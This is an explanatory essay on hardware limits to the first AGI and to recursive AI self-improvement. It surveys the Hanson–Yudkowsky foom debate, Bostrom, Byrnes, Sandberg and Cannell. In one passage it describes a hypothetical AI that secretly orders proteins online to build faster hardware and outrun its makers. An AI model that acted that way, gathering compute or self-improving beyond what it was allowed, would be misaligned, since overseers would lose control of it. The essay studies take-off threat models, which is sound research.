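# Hardware limits on the first AGI and on AI self-improvement

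## The question and the terms it needs

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work a skilled person can, including AI research. People who expect AGI have long disagreed about how much computing hardware it will take and how much that matters. One question is whether the first AGI will need nearly all the hardware its makers can get, or will arrive when hardware is plentiful. The other is how far an AI can improve its own software before it has to wait for more chips, experiments or electrical power.

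Both parts bear on the speed of the *take-off*, the passage from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond it. A take-off is fast if it lasts days to months, and slow if it lasts years or decades. *Superintelligence 6*, part of an online reading guide to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, instead gives Bostrom's "fast" as minutes to days and his "slow" as decades or centuries, with a moderate take-off in between. *Foom* is the informal name for a very fast take-off, lasting days or weeks, that one AI system drives by improving itself. The word appears in the title of *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013), between the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky.

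### Good's argument and the step it leaves out

The idea of runaway self-improvement goes back to the statistician I. J. Good. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) imagined building a machine with the latent intelligence of the baby Newton, educating it, teaching it its own construction, and then asking it to design "a far more economical and larger machine". His more famous paper, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965), defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion".

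Good's "unquestionably" is too strong. Even if each machine can design a better one, an explosion follows only if the improvements stay large enough. Chalmers (2010) supplies the missing premise in *The Singularity*. His proportionality thesis is that a gain in intelligence always brings a proportionate gain in skill at designing AI. If every generation is 10% more intelligent than the last, intelligence grows a hundredfold in 49 generations. But Chalmers also describes how the thesis could fail. A 10% gain might yield only a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. Every machine would still be better than its designer, as Good supposed, but none would be more than about 21% above the starting point.

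*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) frames the issue as the return on "cognitive reinvestment" and illustrates it with a nuclear pile. Physicists describe a pile by a number *k*, roughly how many new neutrons each neutron gives rise to. The reaction dies away if *k* is below one and grows if it is above one. In the AI version, self-improvement fizzles if *k* is below one, produces steady growth like the world economy's if *k* is slightly above one, and leads to an explosion if *k* is far above one.

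The pile also shows that the speed of growth depends on the time between gains as well as their size. The first man-made chain reaction, in Chicago in 1942, had a *k* of 1.0006 and doubled every two minutes. It was that slow only because it depended on the small fraction of neutrons that emerge late. With the same *k* for the prompt neutrons alone, which emerge almost immediately, it would have doubled every tenth of a second. Likewise, for the same gain per step, an AI that improves by rewriting its software or getting hold of existing computers would improve faster than one that needs new chip factories at every step.

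*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) uses the term *generation time* for the time it takes to go once around the loop, from one AI to its improved successor. Ord shows that even in a mathematical model, capability cannot approach infinity at a definite date unless the generation time shrinks rapidly towards zero. In practice something will stop it shrinking, and Ord expects a period of faster-than-exponential progress to end at about that point. This is partly why hardware matters to self-improvement, since training runs and experiments take time and chip factories take years to build.

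### What compute is for

*Compute* is computing power, counted in arithmetic operations (FLOP) or in operations per second (FLOP/s). AI companies use it in three ways. *Training compute* goes into creating the final model, *inference compute* into running the finished model, and *experimental compute* into testing research ideas during development. Outsiders tend to forget the experiments, which use a large share of compute. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* found that its title holds for all three companies it could study. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that final training runs took only 10% of research compute in 2024 at OpenAI, one of the three.

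Too little training compute limits how capable the next model can be. Too little inference compute limits how many copies of the current model can work on its successor. Too little experimental compute leaves ideas untested, however many AI researchers there are to propose them.

*Algorithmic efficiency* is how much capability a given amount of compute yields. It doubles when the same result needs half the compute. For example, Cunningham and colleagues find that the amount of training needed to predict text as well as GPT-2, a language model from 2019, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026.

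Efficiency and hardware multiply. Researchers call the product *effective compute*:

effective compute = training compute × algorithmic efficiency

A developer with ten times the chips and methods ten times as efficient can train a model that would have needed a hundred times the chips with the old methods. Better algorithms therefore raise effective compute even when the developer cannot buy more chips.

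Multiplying training compute by efficiency is a simplification that assumes software can keep substituting for hardware. However, some new methods help only in very large training runs. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which capability equals training compute multiplied by either training compute or efficiency, whichever is smaller. Once efficiency exceeds training compute in that formula, better algorithms add nothing until more chips are available.

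### The edge of available hardware

The dispute about the first AGI comes down to a ratio:

hardware ratio = hardware the developer can get ÷ hardware one AGI needs to run

An AGI is at the edge of available hardware when this ratio is close to one. If "needs to run" means running at about the speed of a person, then on the first day the developer has one AGI, which amounts to one more researcher on the staff. To run a second copy, a faster one or a larger model, the developer would need more chips or a more efficient program.

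If the ratio is a million, which is six orders of magnitude (factors of ten) higher, the developer can start a million copies on the first day. Together they will do about 2,700 years of work in 24 hours. Or it can run a thousand copies at a thousand times human speed, if the chips can run a single copy that fast, and each will do nearly three years of thinking in a day. The developer could also use the hardware for a larger, more intelligent version, which would probably need its own training run first.

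These uses are not interchangeable. Sandberg (2010), in *Why early singularities are softer*, doubted that 10,000 people doing research for one year could achieve more than 1,000 people doing it for ten. Some steps cannot start until earlier ones have finished. If Sandberg is right, a thousand fast copies are more useful than a million slow ones, although even the fast ones must wait for their experiments to run.

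A *hardware overhang* exists when, at the moment someone finds the software for AGI, there is far more hardware than one AGI needs. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* contrasts this with a world in which the software comes while hardware is still expensive, so the first powerful AI is costly and stays rare. An overhang can build up slowly, as chips accumulate for years while nobody knows how to program an AGI. It can also appear suddenly, when new algorithms use existing computers far better than the old ones did, as LessWrong's *Computing Overhang* describes. Such algorithms reduce the hardware one AGI needs without changing how much hardware exists.

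Sandberg, summarising a talk given with Carl Shulman, drew a forecast from this. If hardware is the main obstacle, the first AGI will run on about the biggest machine its makers can afford, and hardware growth will limit later progress. If software is the main obstacle, hardware will have improved beyond what AGI needs by the time the software is ready, and the breakthrough will be sudden. An early take-off should therefore be gradual and a late one sudden, and Sandberg found it hard to argue coherently for a late, gradual one.

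The argument is neat, but it barely applies to training. A developer might need every chip it has to train an AGI and then be able to run a great many copies on the same chips, so a system can be "near the limit" to train but not to run.

The bottom of the ratio also varies. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK's AI Security Institute gives the fewest tokens (the fragments of text a model reads and writes) that any agent used to solve each of 289 software and cybersecurity tasks. Tasks that take people longer also take more tokens, partly because longer jobs have more steps. The hardware one AGI needs therefore depends on how hard the work is and how soon the developer wants it finished.

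### Three claims about AI improving AI

People discussing self-improvement often conflate three claims: that AI helps AI research, that AI can do all of it, and that progress then speeds up by itself. Cunningham and colleagues offer definitions that distinguish them.

The weakest claim is that AI helps AI research. It requires only a *feedback loop*, in which a system's output later becomes an input. Most technologies arguably have one, and AI has had one for a long time. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that the loop can run through AI agents, people, automated tests and computing infrastructure together, so it need not be a single program rewriting its own code.

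Coding agents do speed up AI research, but it is easy to overstate by how much. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), writing at the evaluation group METR, notes that this is not eight times as much research, but still concludes that coding agents had more than doubled a researcher's effective output. *My picture of the present in AI* (2026) estimates more cautiously that a 1.6-fold speed-up in engineering makes AI progress overall 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast. The overall speed-up is smaller because engineering is only part of the labour that goes into better algorithms, which also require experimental compute, and because progress also comes from bigger training runs and more data.

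Full automation is a much stronger claim. Cunningham and colleagues define research as *automatable* when AI, on its own, can make improvements at least as good as those human researchers would make at the same cost. Companies might keep their human researchers even then, because of regulation or because new tools spread slowly.

*Self-sustaining acceleration* means that progress speeds up even when no outside input, such as chips or human researchers, grows. The exact test is whether the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency rises while those inputs stay fixed. If a 1% gain in efficiency raises the flow of new improvements by more than 1%, the growth rate rises and progress accelerates. If the flow rises by exactly 1%, the growth rate stays constant and growth is exponential. If it rises by less, the growth rate gradually falls toward zero.

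Efficiency affects the rate of further improvements in two ways. First, past discoveries can make later ones easier or, as in most industries, harder to find. Second, better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI does more research. In the simplest version of the model, improvement accelerates only if the strengths of these two effects add up to more than one. The second effect depends on several steps whose strengths multiply, so a weakness in one, such as a lack of experimental compute, weakens the whole effect. A rough calibration by Cunningham and colleagues puts the total below one for now, though rising.

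Good inferred acceleration directly from automation. That inference fails if ideas become harder to find faster than the machines become better at finding them. Acceleration is also possible without full automation, because its definition holds the number of human researchers constant but doesn't require it to be zero. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026) warns that an AI can get better at improving AI for a few generations without any sustained acceleration.

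Even research on the subject mixes these ideas up. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) defines an intelligence explosion as AI building better AI, faster each time, "resulting in exponential growth", until the process sustains itself without people. Exponential growth is growth at a constant percentage rate, so it is not acceleration by the test above. A researcher who expects full automation but no acceleration can neither fully accept nor fully reject that definition.

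"Intelligence explosion" has no fixed meaning. Cunningham and colleagues reserve it for capabilities that reach infinity in finite time, which is a much stricter condition than Good needed. Ord shows that growth can stay faster than exponential forever without reaching infinity in finite time. The narrower term *software intelligence explosion* is more useful here. It means accelerating AI progress that comes from AI improving AI software while the amount of hardware stays the same.

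There are four main positions. Yudkowsky argues for a fast take-off on existing hardware. Others expect the first AGI to strain the available hardware, which would slow later progress. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* considers runaway software progress on a fixed stock of chips plausible. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, finds the growth assumptions behind such forecasts poorly supported, and such sceptics expect diminishing returns. The positions differ on five points: how many copies of an AGI existing hardware could run, whether gains in AI software outpace the effort they require, whether more AI researchers can make up for scarce compute, how much chip manufacturing and specialised hardware limit progress, and how much AI systems have improved AI so far.

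## The case for a fast take-off on hardware already in place

Yudkowsky holds that an AI could go from roughly human level to far beyond it on computers that already exist. He made the case in a blog debate with Hanson in late 2008 and restated it five years later in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*.

### Folding the curve in on itself

The 2008 posts "Recursive Self-Improvement" and "Hard Takeoff" rest on a difference between AI and people. People invented farming, science and computers but could never use them to enlarge their own brains, speed up their neurons or redesign how they think, whereas an AI could use its gains to improve the mind that produced them.

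Yudkowsky calls this "folding in". Suppose that human researchers double the speed of computers every 18 months. If the researchers were programs running on those computers, the first doubling would take 18 months, the second nine and the third four and a half, and speed would become infinite after 36 months. He uses this example to argue that a trend measured while people did the research may not last once much faster researchers take over. He does not expect speeds to grow this way, and by 2013 he expected faster chips to play little part in a take-off.

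He concludes that a self-improving AI will either stall or improve at a runaway pace. An AI too weak to find worthwhile improvements stops until someone helps it, as every AI had done by 2013. If it is strong enough, each improvement helps it find the next. He expects few systems to stay for long in the narrow range between these outcomes. That expectation is reasonable for an AI working alone, but much less so for a company in which people and AI systems work together and the stock of chips keeps growing, because such a company can move gradually from mostly human to mostly machine research.

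He expects an AI to start with existing hardware because small, quick gains compound. A gain of 0.1% an hour, reinvested each hour, grows to more than 6,000-fold in a year, far more than a single hundredfold gain that takes the whole year. An AI trying to improve quickly would therefore build chip factories only if every faster method had failed.

In Yudkowsky's scenario, the AI doesn't need ordinary chip factories. It learns to predict how proteins fold, orders custom proteins online from laboratories, and uses them to build molecular machinery that makes faster processors. This step looks less plausible now, because Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, a specialised program, largely solved structure prediction for single proteins in 2020 and no molecular factories have followed.

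Yudkowsky also considered an AI that already fills an enormous computer when it reaches human level. He found this case hard to analyse and could not rule it out, but he doubted that it would guarantee a slow take-off. An AI that needs so much hardware probably has poor algorithms, so it has more to gain from better ones. If a program needs a whole data centre to do one person's thinking, making it a thousand times more efficient would let the same data centre run a thousand copies. He did not estimate how long it would take to find a gain of that size.

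More hardware could itself set off the take-off. A design whose self-improvement stalls on a modest computer might become self-sustaining if an incautious group ran it on a hundred thousand times as much hardware, because each improvement to the program would then be worth more. Yudkowsky saw very little way to estimate the probability of this.

### Evidence from brains and chess

One objection is that each gain in intelligence may require far more computing power than the last. In many search problems, the number of possibilities multiplies with every step ahead, so each equal gain in performance takes several times as much computing power as the one before. For example, each doubling of the hardware adds only a fixed number of points to a chess program's rating if the program itself stays the same.

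Yudkowsky answers by pointing to the evolution of the human brain. Natural selection works slowly and without foresight, yet our ancestors' brains kept improving without each step taking ten times as long as the one before. In his rough chronology, *Homo erectus* appeared about 3.2 million years after *Australopithecus*, and *Homo sapiens* 1.8 million years after that.

He also argues from brain size. The human brain uses about a fifth of the body's energy. A mutation might let it do the same thinking with less. If more thinking were of little use, or extra neurons added little thinking, evolution would then favor a smaller brain. Instead, the brain grew to about four times the size of a chimpanzee's, so better neural algorithms must have made extra brain tissue more worthwhile. Economists call this effect the Jevons paradox. For example, when lamps become more efficient, people may spend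 more on lighting in total because each unit of electricity produces more light. By analogy, better AI software would raise the value of every chip, and more chips would raise the value of better software.

This is good evidence against the strongest form of the objection, that better thinking always needs exponentially more hardware. A fourfold increase in brain size is small compared with the difference between what humans and chimpanzees can do. But we can't infer from it how fast AI would improve. Fossil skulls are a crude measure of thinking ability, and selection for intelligence probably intensified over time, so the later gains may have required stronger selection. Yudkowsky replies that a mutation with a very small advantage usually dies out, so evolution would have stalled if further improvements had brought almost no advantage.

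Another explanation is that humans pulled ahead by crossing a threshold once, when language let them pool their knowledge. An AI that starts with human knowledge could not cross it again. Yudkowsky accepts that such thresholds exist but doubts that humans have already crossed them all.

Chess offers a more direct comparison. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, had a rating of about 2,700 and ran at 11.8 billion operations per second. A later program, Deep Rybka 3, reached 3,202 on a desktop computer running at 2.4 billion, making it about 500 points stronger with about a fifth of the computing power. The true software gain was probably larger, because Deep Blue also had hundreds of chips built only for chess. The example shows that better software can greatly improve performance on the same hardware, but it is much weaker evidence that such improvements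 can happen quickly, since human programmers took about a decade to make them.

### Hanson's objections

Hanson doubted that one project could improve itself until it overtook everyone else. In the 2008 debate, he imagined a company, UberTool, that plans to privately use a set of tools to improve those same tools until it can enter and dominate most industries. He asked what would persuade an investor that UberTool had even a tiny chance of succeeding.

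The nearest real case Hanson knew of was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 that people use computers to build better computer tools. By 1968 Engelbart's team could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Hanson thought it hard to imagine better conditions for a take-off, because the team understood the century's most powerful invention before almost anyone else and used its own tools to improve them. Yet Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. Hanson thought this happened because most tools need, besides a few key ideas, "thousands of small insights" from a large community of builders and users.

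He also thought leaks would keep competitors close together. He argued that the transitions to farming and industry left a smaller gap between winners and losers than earlier transitions had, mainly because others could copy what worked.

Hanson inferred from the few earlier jumps in growth that after the next one, the economy could double every week to month. He pictured a society of software copies of scanned human brains, in which anyone with computers could quickly gain skilled workers by running copies on them. The disagreement was over whether this fast growth would spread across the whole economy or stay inside one project.

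Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's loop lacked its most important link, because better tools helped the team work but did not improve the team's brains. He called the missing property "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes one of its own inputs. Hanson answered that he did not see why AIs would build up a greater advantage than human teams with tools.

Yudkowsky also thought that Hanson's model left out the best uses of computing power. He argued that a fixed amount of hardware is better used to run larger or faster minds than to run more of them, and that better-designed minds are a better use still, since no number of chimpanzees can do the intellectual work of a human. As an example of the weakness of numbers, he cited a 1999 chess game in which Kasparov beat a "World Team" with more than 50,000 contributors. He later learned that Kasparov had been reading the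 team's online discussions, and conceded that this weakened the example substantially. Hanson responded to the wider criticism by saying that leaving something out of a model does not mean thinking it negligible.

Hanson and Yudkowsky also disagreed about the underlying question of method. Hanson wanted to use only concepts that had worked on familiar cases, and warned that people who imagine the future in detail forget how quickly errors accumulate. Yudkowsky answered that every growth curve in history came from the same human brain, so none of them could be trusted once that changed. He added that people who forecast by comparison with the past get different answers because they choose different comparisons. Hanson chose farming and industry, while the futurist Ray Kurzweil chose Moore's law.

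Hanson has so far been closer to the truth about where progress comes from. A large industry built today's AI. Yudkowsky had expected a small group to do it, and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano counts that against Yudkowsky's judgement. But Yudkowsky's central claim is about a later stage, when AI does the research itself, and the history of human-led research cannot settle that.

### Bostrom on overhang and recalcitrance

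Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) expresses the speed of a take-off as a ratio:

rate of improvement in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of skilled effort that goes into improving the AI. Recalcitrance is how hard the AI is to improve, so it is low when a little effort brings a large gain. A take-off can be fast because the effort is very large, because the AI is easy to improve, or for both reasons.

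Once the AI does most of the work of improving itself, optimisation power rises as the AI improves. If that power rises in proportion to intelligence and recalcitrance stays the same, the AI's intelligence grows exponentially. If recalcitrance falls, it grows even faster. If recalcitrance instead rises in proportion to intelligence, the two increases cancel out and the AI improves by the same amount each year.

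In the formula, a hardware overhang keeps recalcitrance low as long as the developer can improve the AI by putting spare machines to work. Once the AI is using all the hardware its developer can get, further gains must come from better software or newly made chips.

The ratio helps show where people disagree, but it cannot settle the disagreement, because the only way to measure recalcitrance is to observe how much progress a given effort brings.

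### AGI on a gaming PC

The size of any overhang depends on how much hardware one AGI needs. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Byrnes (2023) gave a 75% probability that a high-end gaming PC from 2023 could run one at human speed, and an 85% probability that a high-end gaming PC sold in 2033 could run one at no less than a fifth of human speed.

He used "human-level" to mean as good at science as the mathematician John von Neumann, which is a higher bar than most definitions of AGI. He also allowed for about three years of work on efficiency after the method for building such an AI becomes widely known. The estimate therefore applies to a fairly mature AGI, and the first one could need much more.

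Byrnes starts from the brain, which already does what an AGI would have to do. It has about 10¹⁴ synapses, the connections through which neurons signal to each other, and he takes each to carry between 0.1 and 1 signals per second:

10¹⁴ synapses × 0.1 to 1 signals per second × 1 operation per signal = 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ operations per second

The report Byrnes drew on, by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, allows up to 100 operations per signal. Byrnes used one because he thinks the useful work at a synapse is simple. He then argued that even this is too high, since a programmer who understood the brain's method could write it directly for a computer chip. Imitating every neuron would be like multiplying two numbers by simulating each transistor of a pocket calculator. He guessed that writing the method directly might reduce the computation by a factor of 100, though he said he had no justification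 for the number. He therefore called 10¹⁴ operations per second a very conservative upper bound. The graphics card in his example, Nvidia's RTX 4090, performs 8.3 × 10¹³ operations per second.

His memory estimate is more surprising. He guessed that GPT-3, a language model from 2020, would compress to 100 gigabytes and still hold a hundred times as much general knowledge as a person, so a person's general knowledge would take up about one gigabyte. If this kind of knowledge occupies a tenth of the cortex, the brain's outer layer, the whole cortex holds about 10 gigabytes, or just under 100 billion bits. That is a thousandth of a bit per synapse. As a check, he noted that someone who permanently stored 100 bits every second for 25 years would accumulate about the same amount. The graphics card could read all 10 gigabytes 100 times per second.

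Byrnes corrected this part in June 2024. He raised the limit to 100 gigabytes after a reader reminded him of Kim Peek, who reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books almost word for word. He also admitted that he had confused what a brain usefully knows with the capacity it needs to learn. A learner may have to track a vast number of weak hypotheses, nearly all of them false, in case one turns out to be right.

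He kept his probabilities, arguing that he had left room for error and that most thoughts use only a small part of memory. But the correction matters more than that suggests, because at 100 gigabytes the card could read the whole store only ten times per second, and the store would no longer fit in the card's 24 gigabytes of memory. Jacob Cannell, who has written at length on brains and computing, also criticizes the estimate over memory.

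When Byrnes wrote, the median estimate of 108 forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus was that AGI would need 3 × 10¹⁷ operations per second, about 3,000 times his upper bound. He suspected that they had in mind a less capable AI, one that a huge and inefficient language model might match. If so, both figures could be right, and the first system that most people would call an AGI could still need a great deal of hardware.

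### A new method, found suddenly

*Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025) uses these estimates to forecast a take-off. Byrnes expects superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human level, to arrive with very little hardware and very little warning. He expects it to come from a learning method closer to that of the human cortex than the one behind large language models, which he does not expect ever to reach superintelligence.

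Byrnes's main evidence is the human cortex. It consists of roughly 100 million similar units, and its design fits in a small genome. With that design, people learned to farm, program and build rockets, none of which evolution had prepared them for. Nobody yet understands how the cortex works. Byrnes infers that a fairly simple and very powerful learning method is still to be found.

He also expects training to take less than a thousandth of the compute that went into the largest language models of 2022. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, and a thousandth of that is 2 × 10²². Ten of Nvidia's H100 data-centre chips, working at full capacity, could do that many in a little over three weeks, which is close to his guess of a couple of weeks.

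The boldest part of Byrnes's forecast is that 0 to 30 person-years of research will separate the first impressive results of the new method from superintelligence, over at most about two years. *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of rapid AI progress, puts the figure in the millions of person-years. Byrnes argues that language models get much of their ability by imitating human writing, which brings them near human level quickly but leaves it unclear how to go further. A brain-like AI would have to work out most things for itself, so any obstacle that could stop it above human level would probably have stopped it earlier. Simple changes such as more speed, more artificial neurons and more copies would take it further.

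Byrnes expects what Bostrom calls recalcitrance, the difficulty of making a system more intelligent, to be low. Most others who forecast a fast take-off think it will be high but expect AI labour to overcome it. Byrnes's forecast of a sudden take-off therefore does not depend on self-improvement, which would only shorten an already short period.

For the same reason, he doubts that the first AGI must run on a giant cluster. Researchers try far more ideas on small computers than on large ones, so a new method could well come from a university group or a start-up. If the method improved quickly with scale, the group might bring it to human level on its existing machines, instead of spending months adapting it to the world's largest data centre and persuading investors to pay. Because its experiments would be cheap, the group would also be under much less pressure to release early versions for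 revenue. On this view, the enormous clusters built for language models don't show how much hardware AGI needs.

### Would someone have found it already?

One objection is that such a valuable method would not stay undiscovered, because companies spend billions looking for better AI and technologies expected to make large profits rarely arrive in one leap. Byrnes concedes that such leaps are rare but points to exceptions such as wheeled suitcases, which took a long time to appear although nothing prevented them.

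He also cited the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers that had remained unsolved despite a million-dollar prize. He noted that a proof can take a lot of work to find and still look elegant in hindsight.

Language models might also find the new method themselves, in which case the discovery would come from the AI progress that Byrnes treats as secondary. He expects language models to remain research aids, like search engines and programming tools, and says he is concerned with what happens after the discovery, whoever makes it.

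Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, raised a more damaging objection in a comment on the essay. He argued that someone will have a worse version of the method before anyone has the complete one. That version might need 1,000 times as much compute as the brain, but a company with a giant cluster could still run it. Greenblatt expects such a system to automate large parts of AI research more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming card. He also expects developers to combine early versions with language models, which would make the change more gradual. As for simplicity, he thinks a 30-page guide could convey the core of today's language models, yet they took many years of research.

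Another commenter added that evolution builds in small steps, each of which must be useful by itself, so the brain's method should consist of many parts that help separately. Byrnes answered that an incomplete version of the method would not do anything impressive that language models cannot already do, so outsiders would notice it only when it was nearly finished.

Greenblatt's argument is stronger. Byrnes's estimate for the gaming PC assumed three years of efficiency work after the method became known. In 2025 he assumed instead that most of that work would happen before anyone takes notice. If the first working version is still inefficient, the developers with the most hardware will be the first to get much out of it, and the take-off will begin on large clusters.

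The record of AI progress so far offers only limited evidence for either side. People who expect a gradual take-off point out that capabilities have improved along fairly smooth trends. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested four measures of capability and found strong evidence of acceleration in three. It attributes the acceleration to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. A new technique can therefore speed up progress, but this acceleration occurred within the same family of models and fell far short of the jump that Byrnes describes.

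Byrnes looked for support in the history of language models. If their efficiency came from thousands of small discoveries, a new method would probably need thousands as well, much as Hanson argued about tools. An earlier estimate put the total gain in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023 at 22,000-fold. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) removed key innovations one at a time in small training runs and could account for a gain of less than tenfold.

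*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (Byrnes, 2026) builds on that result. Byrnes thinks most of the apparent gain came from the Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, and from a later correction to how developers balance model size against training data. He estimates that all other improvements to the core learning method since 2018 add up to less than tenfold. His first estimate was three- to fivefold, but he raised it within days after readers commented. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, describes a pattern closer to Hanson's, in which companies regularly find many small improvements of about 1.2-fold, some of twofold and the occasional one of tenfold. Byrnes suspects that Amodei counts some hardware gains twice, but admits that he has never trained a language model.

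If Byrnes is right, one or two large ideas produced most of the progress, which makes another sudden advance more plausible. But the Transformer, the most important idea in the field so far, had a greater advantage over older designs in larger training runs, so it most helped those with the most hardware. That makes it a poor precedent for AGI on a gaming PC.

### Does delay make the overhang worse?

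The idea of an overhang has become an argument against slowing AI down. If chips keep accumulating while AGI is held back, it will arrive more suddenly because more hardware will already be available. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote in 2023 that shorter timelines would probably mean a slower take-off "due to less of a compute overhang", and would make coordination easier.

Byrnes answers that it is too late for this to matter much. If one gaming PC can run an AGI, the world already has enough chips to run an enormous number of them, and building AGI sooner would not make hardware scarce again. The strength of Altman's argument depends on the hardware ratio. Suppose a delay multiplies the available hardware by 100. If there was enough for one AGI before the delay, there is enough for 100 after it, which could change the take-off a great deal. If there was already enough for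 a million, going to 100 million probably adds less, because research has steps that more workers cannot shorten.

In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes says he would prefer AGI to come later, because work on making it safe is far from finished. But he doubts that campaigns against large language models would delay it at all, since the researchers he worries about use small computers and publish their ideas.

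Another weakness in the argument for haste is that the supply of chips doesn't grow by itself. Companies buy AI chips largely because AI keeps improving and people pay for it. A halt to larger models would weaken that demand, and a government able to enforce one could also limit chip production. The usual way to reach AGI sooner is to buy more hardware, which may shorten the time in which chips accumulate but also makes them accumulate faster.

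## The case that the first AGI will strain the hardware available

In 2010 the usual argument for AGI within a few decades was that computers more powerful than a human brain would soon be cheap and programmers would probably need no more than another two decades to write the software, so human-level AI would arrive before 2060. Shulman and Sandberg (2010), in *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, found versions of this argument in the work of the roboticist Hans Moravec, the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff and the writer Vernor Vinge. Critics replied that having fast computers doesn't mean knowing how to program an AGI. Shulman and Sandberg pointed out that the disagreement about when AGI will arrive also bears on how fast the take-off will be.

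### Why an early AGI would mean a softer take-off

*Why early singularities are softer* describes a hardware-limited case in which the first AGI fills the largest machine its makers can afford, such as a future equivalent of the supercomputer Sequoia, and the take-off at first goes only as fast as hardware grows. In the software-limited case, the AGI comes later, when there is already more hardware than it needs (a "hardware overhang"), and the take-off can be sudden. Salamon (2011), writing for the institute where Yudkowsky worked, noted that most AI researchers of the time suspected software was the bottleneck. If they were right, the first AGIs might think much faster than people from the start.

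For example, suppose the hardware a project can afford doubles every two years and is just enough for one AGI in year zero. If the software is ready in year zero, the project starts with one AGI, and hardware growth alone takes 20 years to turn it into about a thousand. If the software is ready only in year 20, the project starts with about a thousand. Hardware grows by the same amount in both cases, but in the second it grows before the first AGI exists.

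Sandberg thought software was probably the harder problem. Since 1970, hardware capacity had grown a billionfold and the number of people in computer science had grown twentyfold, but AI had not improved as radically. Better hardware had helped in chess, text processing and computer vision, but better software had often helped more.

Sandberg also thought a late, sudden take-off would be more dangerous, since it would leave little time to make the AI safe. One way to avoid it would be to speed up work on brain emulation, which means running a scanned human brain as software. He expected emulation to depend more on hardware, and so to arrive more gradually. But if neuroscience turned out to be the slowest part to develop, there would be a hardware overhang when emulations arrived too.

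### Assumptions behind the forecast

The argument assumes that hardware growth is steady and independent of AI. That was reasonable in 2010, when chips improved steadily for everyone, but AI has since become a main reason for making chips. Epoch AI finds that the computing capacity added each quarter grew about sixfold a year in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the world's total capacity tripled in 2025. At that rate, a thousandfold surplus takes a little over six years to develop, so an AGI that is only a few years "late" could arrive when there is already a large overhang.

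The argument also assumes that AI reaches human level at a single moment. Ord (2025) notes in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* that AI is already much better than people at some tasks and much worse at others. Systems that can do part of AI research will therefore speed it up before any system can do all of it, and some of the take-off will happen before the first AGI.

Most importantly, the hardware-limited case requires an AGI that is expensive to *run*, and not only to train.

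### Cannell's bound on a take-off without new chips

*Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* (Cannell, 2023) reaches a similar forecast by a different method. It estimates how far an AGI could improve itself in a week if it had every suitable chip in the world, but no new chips and no large gain in software efficiency. It assumes that to improve itself an AGI must design a better learning method and then train a new model with it, so the compute needed for each training run limits its self-improvement.

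He put the world's stock at no more than a million top graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most AI training:

10⁶ GPUs × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s × 86,400 seconds ≈ 10²⁶ FLOP per day

He estimated that training a human-level system takes 10²⁴ to 10²⁶ FLOP, and assumed that each further level of capability takes ten times as much as the one before. On those figures, the training runs would take this long:

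| Level above human | Time if human level takes 10²⁴ FLOP | Time if human level takes 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.8 hours | 11.6 days |
| 2 | 28 hours | 116 days |
| 3 | 11.6 days | 3.2 years |
| 4 | 116 days | 32 years |

If reaching human level takes 10²⁶ FLOP, the AGI cannot finish even one more level in a week. If it takes 10²⁴, the AGI finishes two more levels in about 31 hours, but doesn't finish the third until almost 13 days after the start. Cannell wrote that it could perhaps reach three levels in a week, but his own figures allow only two. The error doesn't weaken his argument, because the correct number is lower.

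More importantly, each run takes ten times as long as the last, so with fixed hardware and efficiency, self-improvement starts quickly and then almost stops. The factor of ten is a guess, however. Cannell noted that the gap between successive GPT models looked more like a factor of a hundred, which would allow only one further level in a week even in the case that needs less compute.

The stock of chips is now much larger. Epoch AI estimates that the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 are equivalent to about 20 million H100s, each roughly as fast as the GPUs in Cannell's calculation. If an AGI could use them all, it could finish four further levels in a week in the case that needs less compute and two in the case that needs more. The bound is therefore considerably looser than in 2023.

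Cannell used the brain to estimate a range for training compute. He estimated that the brain performs about 10¹⁴ synaptic operations per second, which might be equivalent to as much as 10¹⁶ FLOP/s on a GPU. Over 10⁹ seconds, or about 32 years, that comes to between 10²³ and 10²⁵ operations. He set the range for GPUs ten times higher. That range is wide mostly because it is unclear how much memory speed matters, given that a GPU can do about a thousand calculations in the time it takes to fetch one number from memory.

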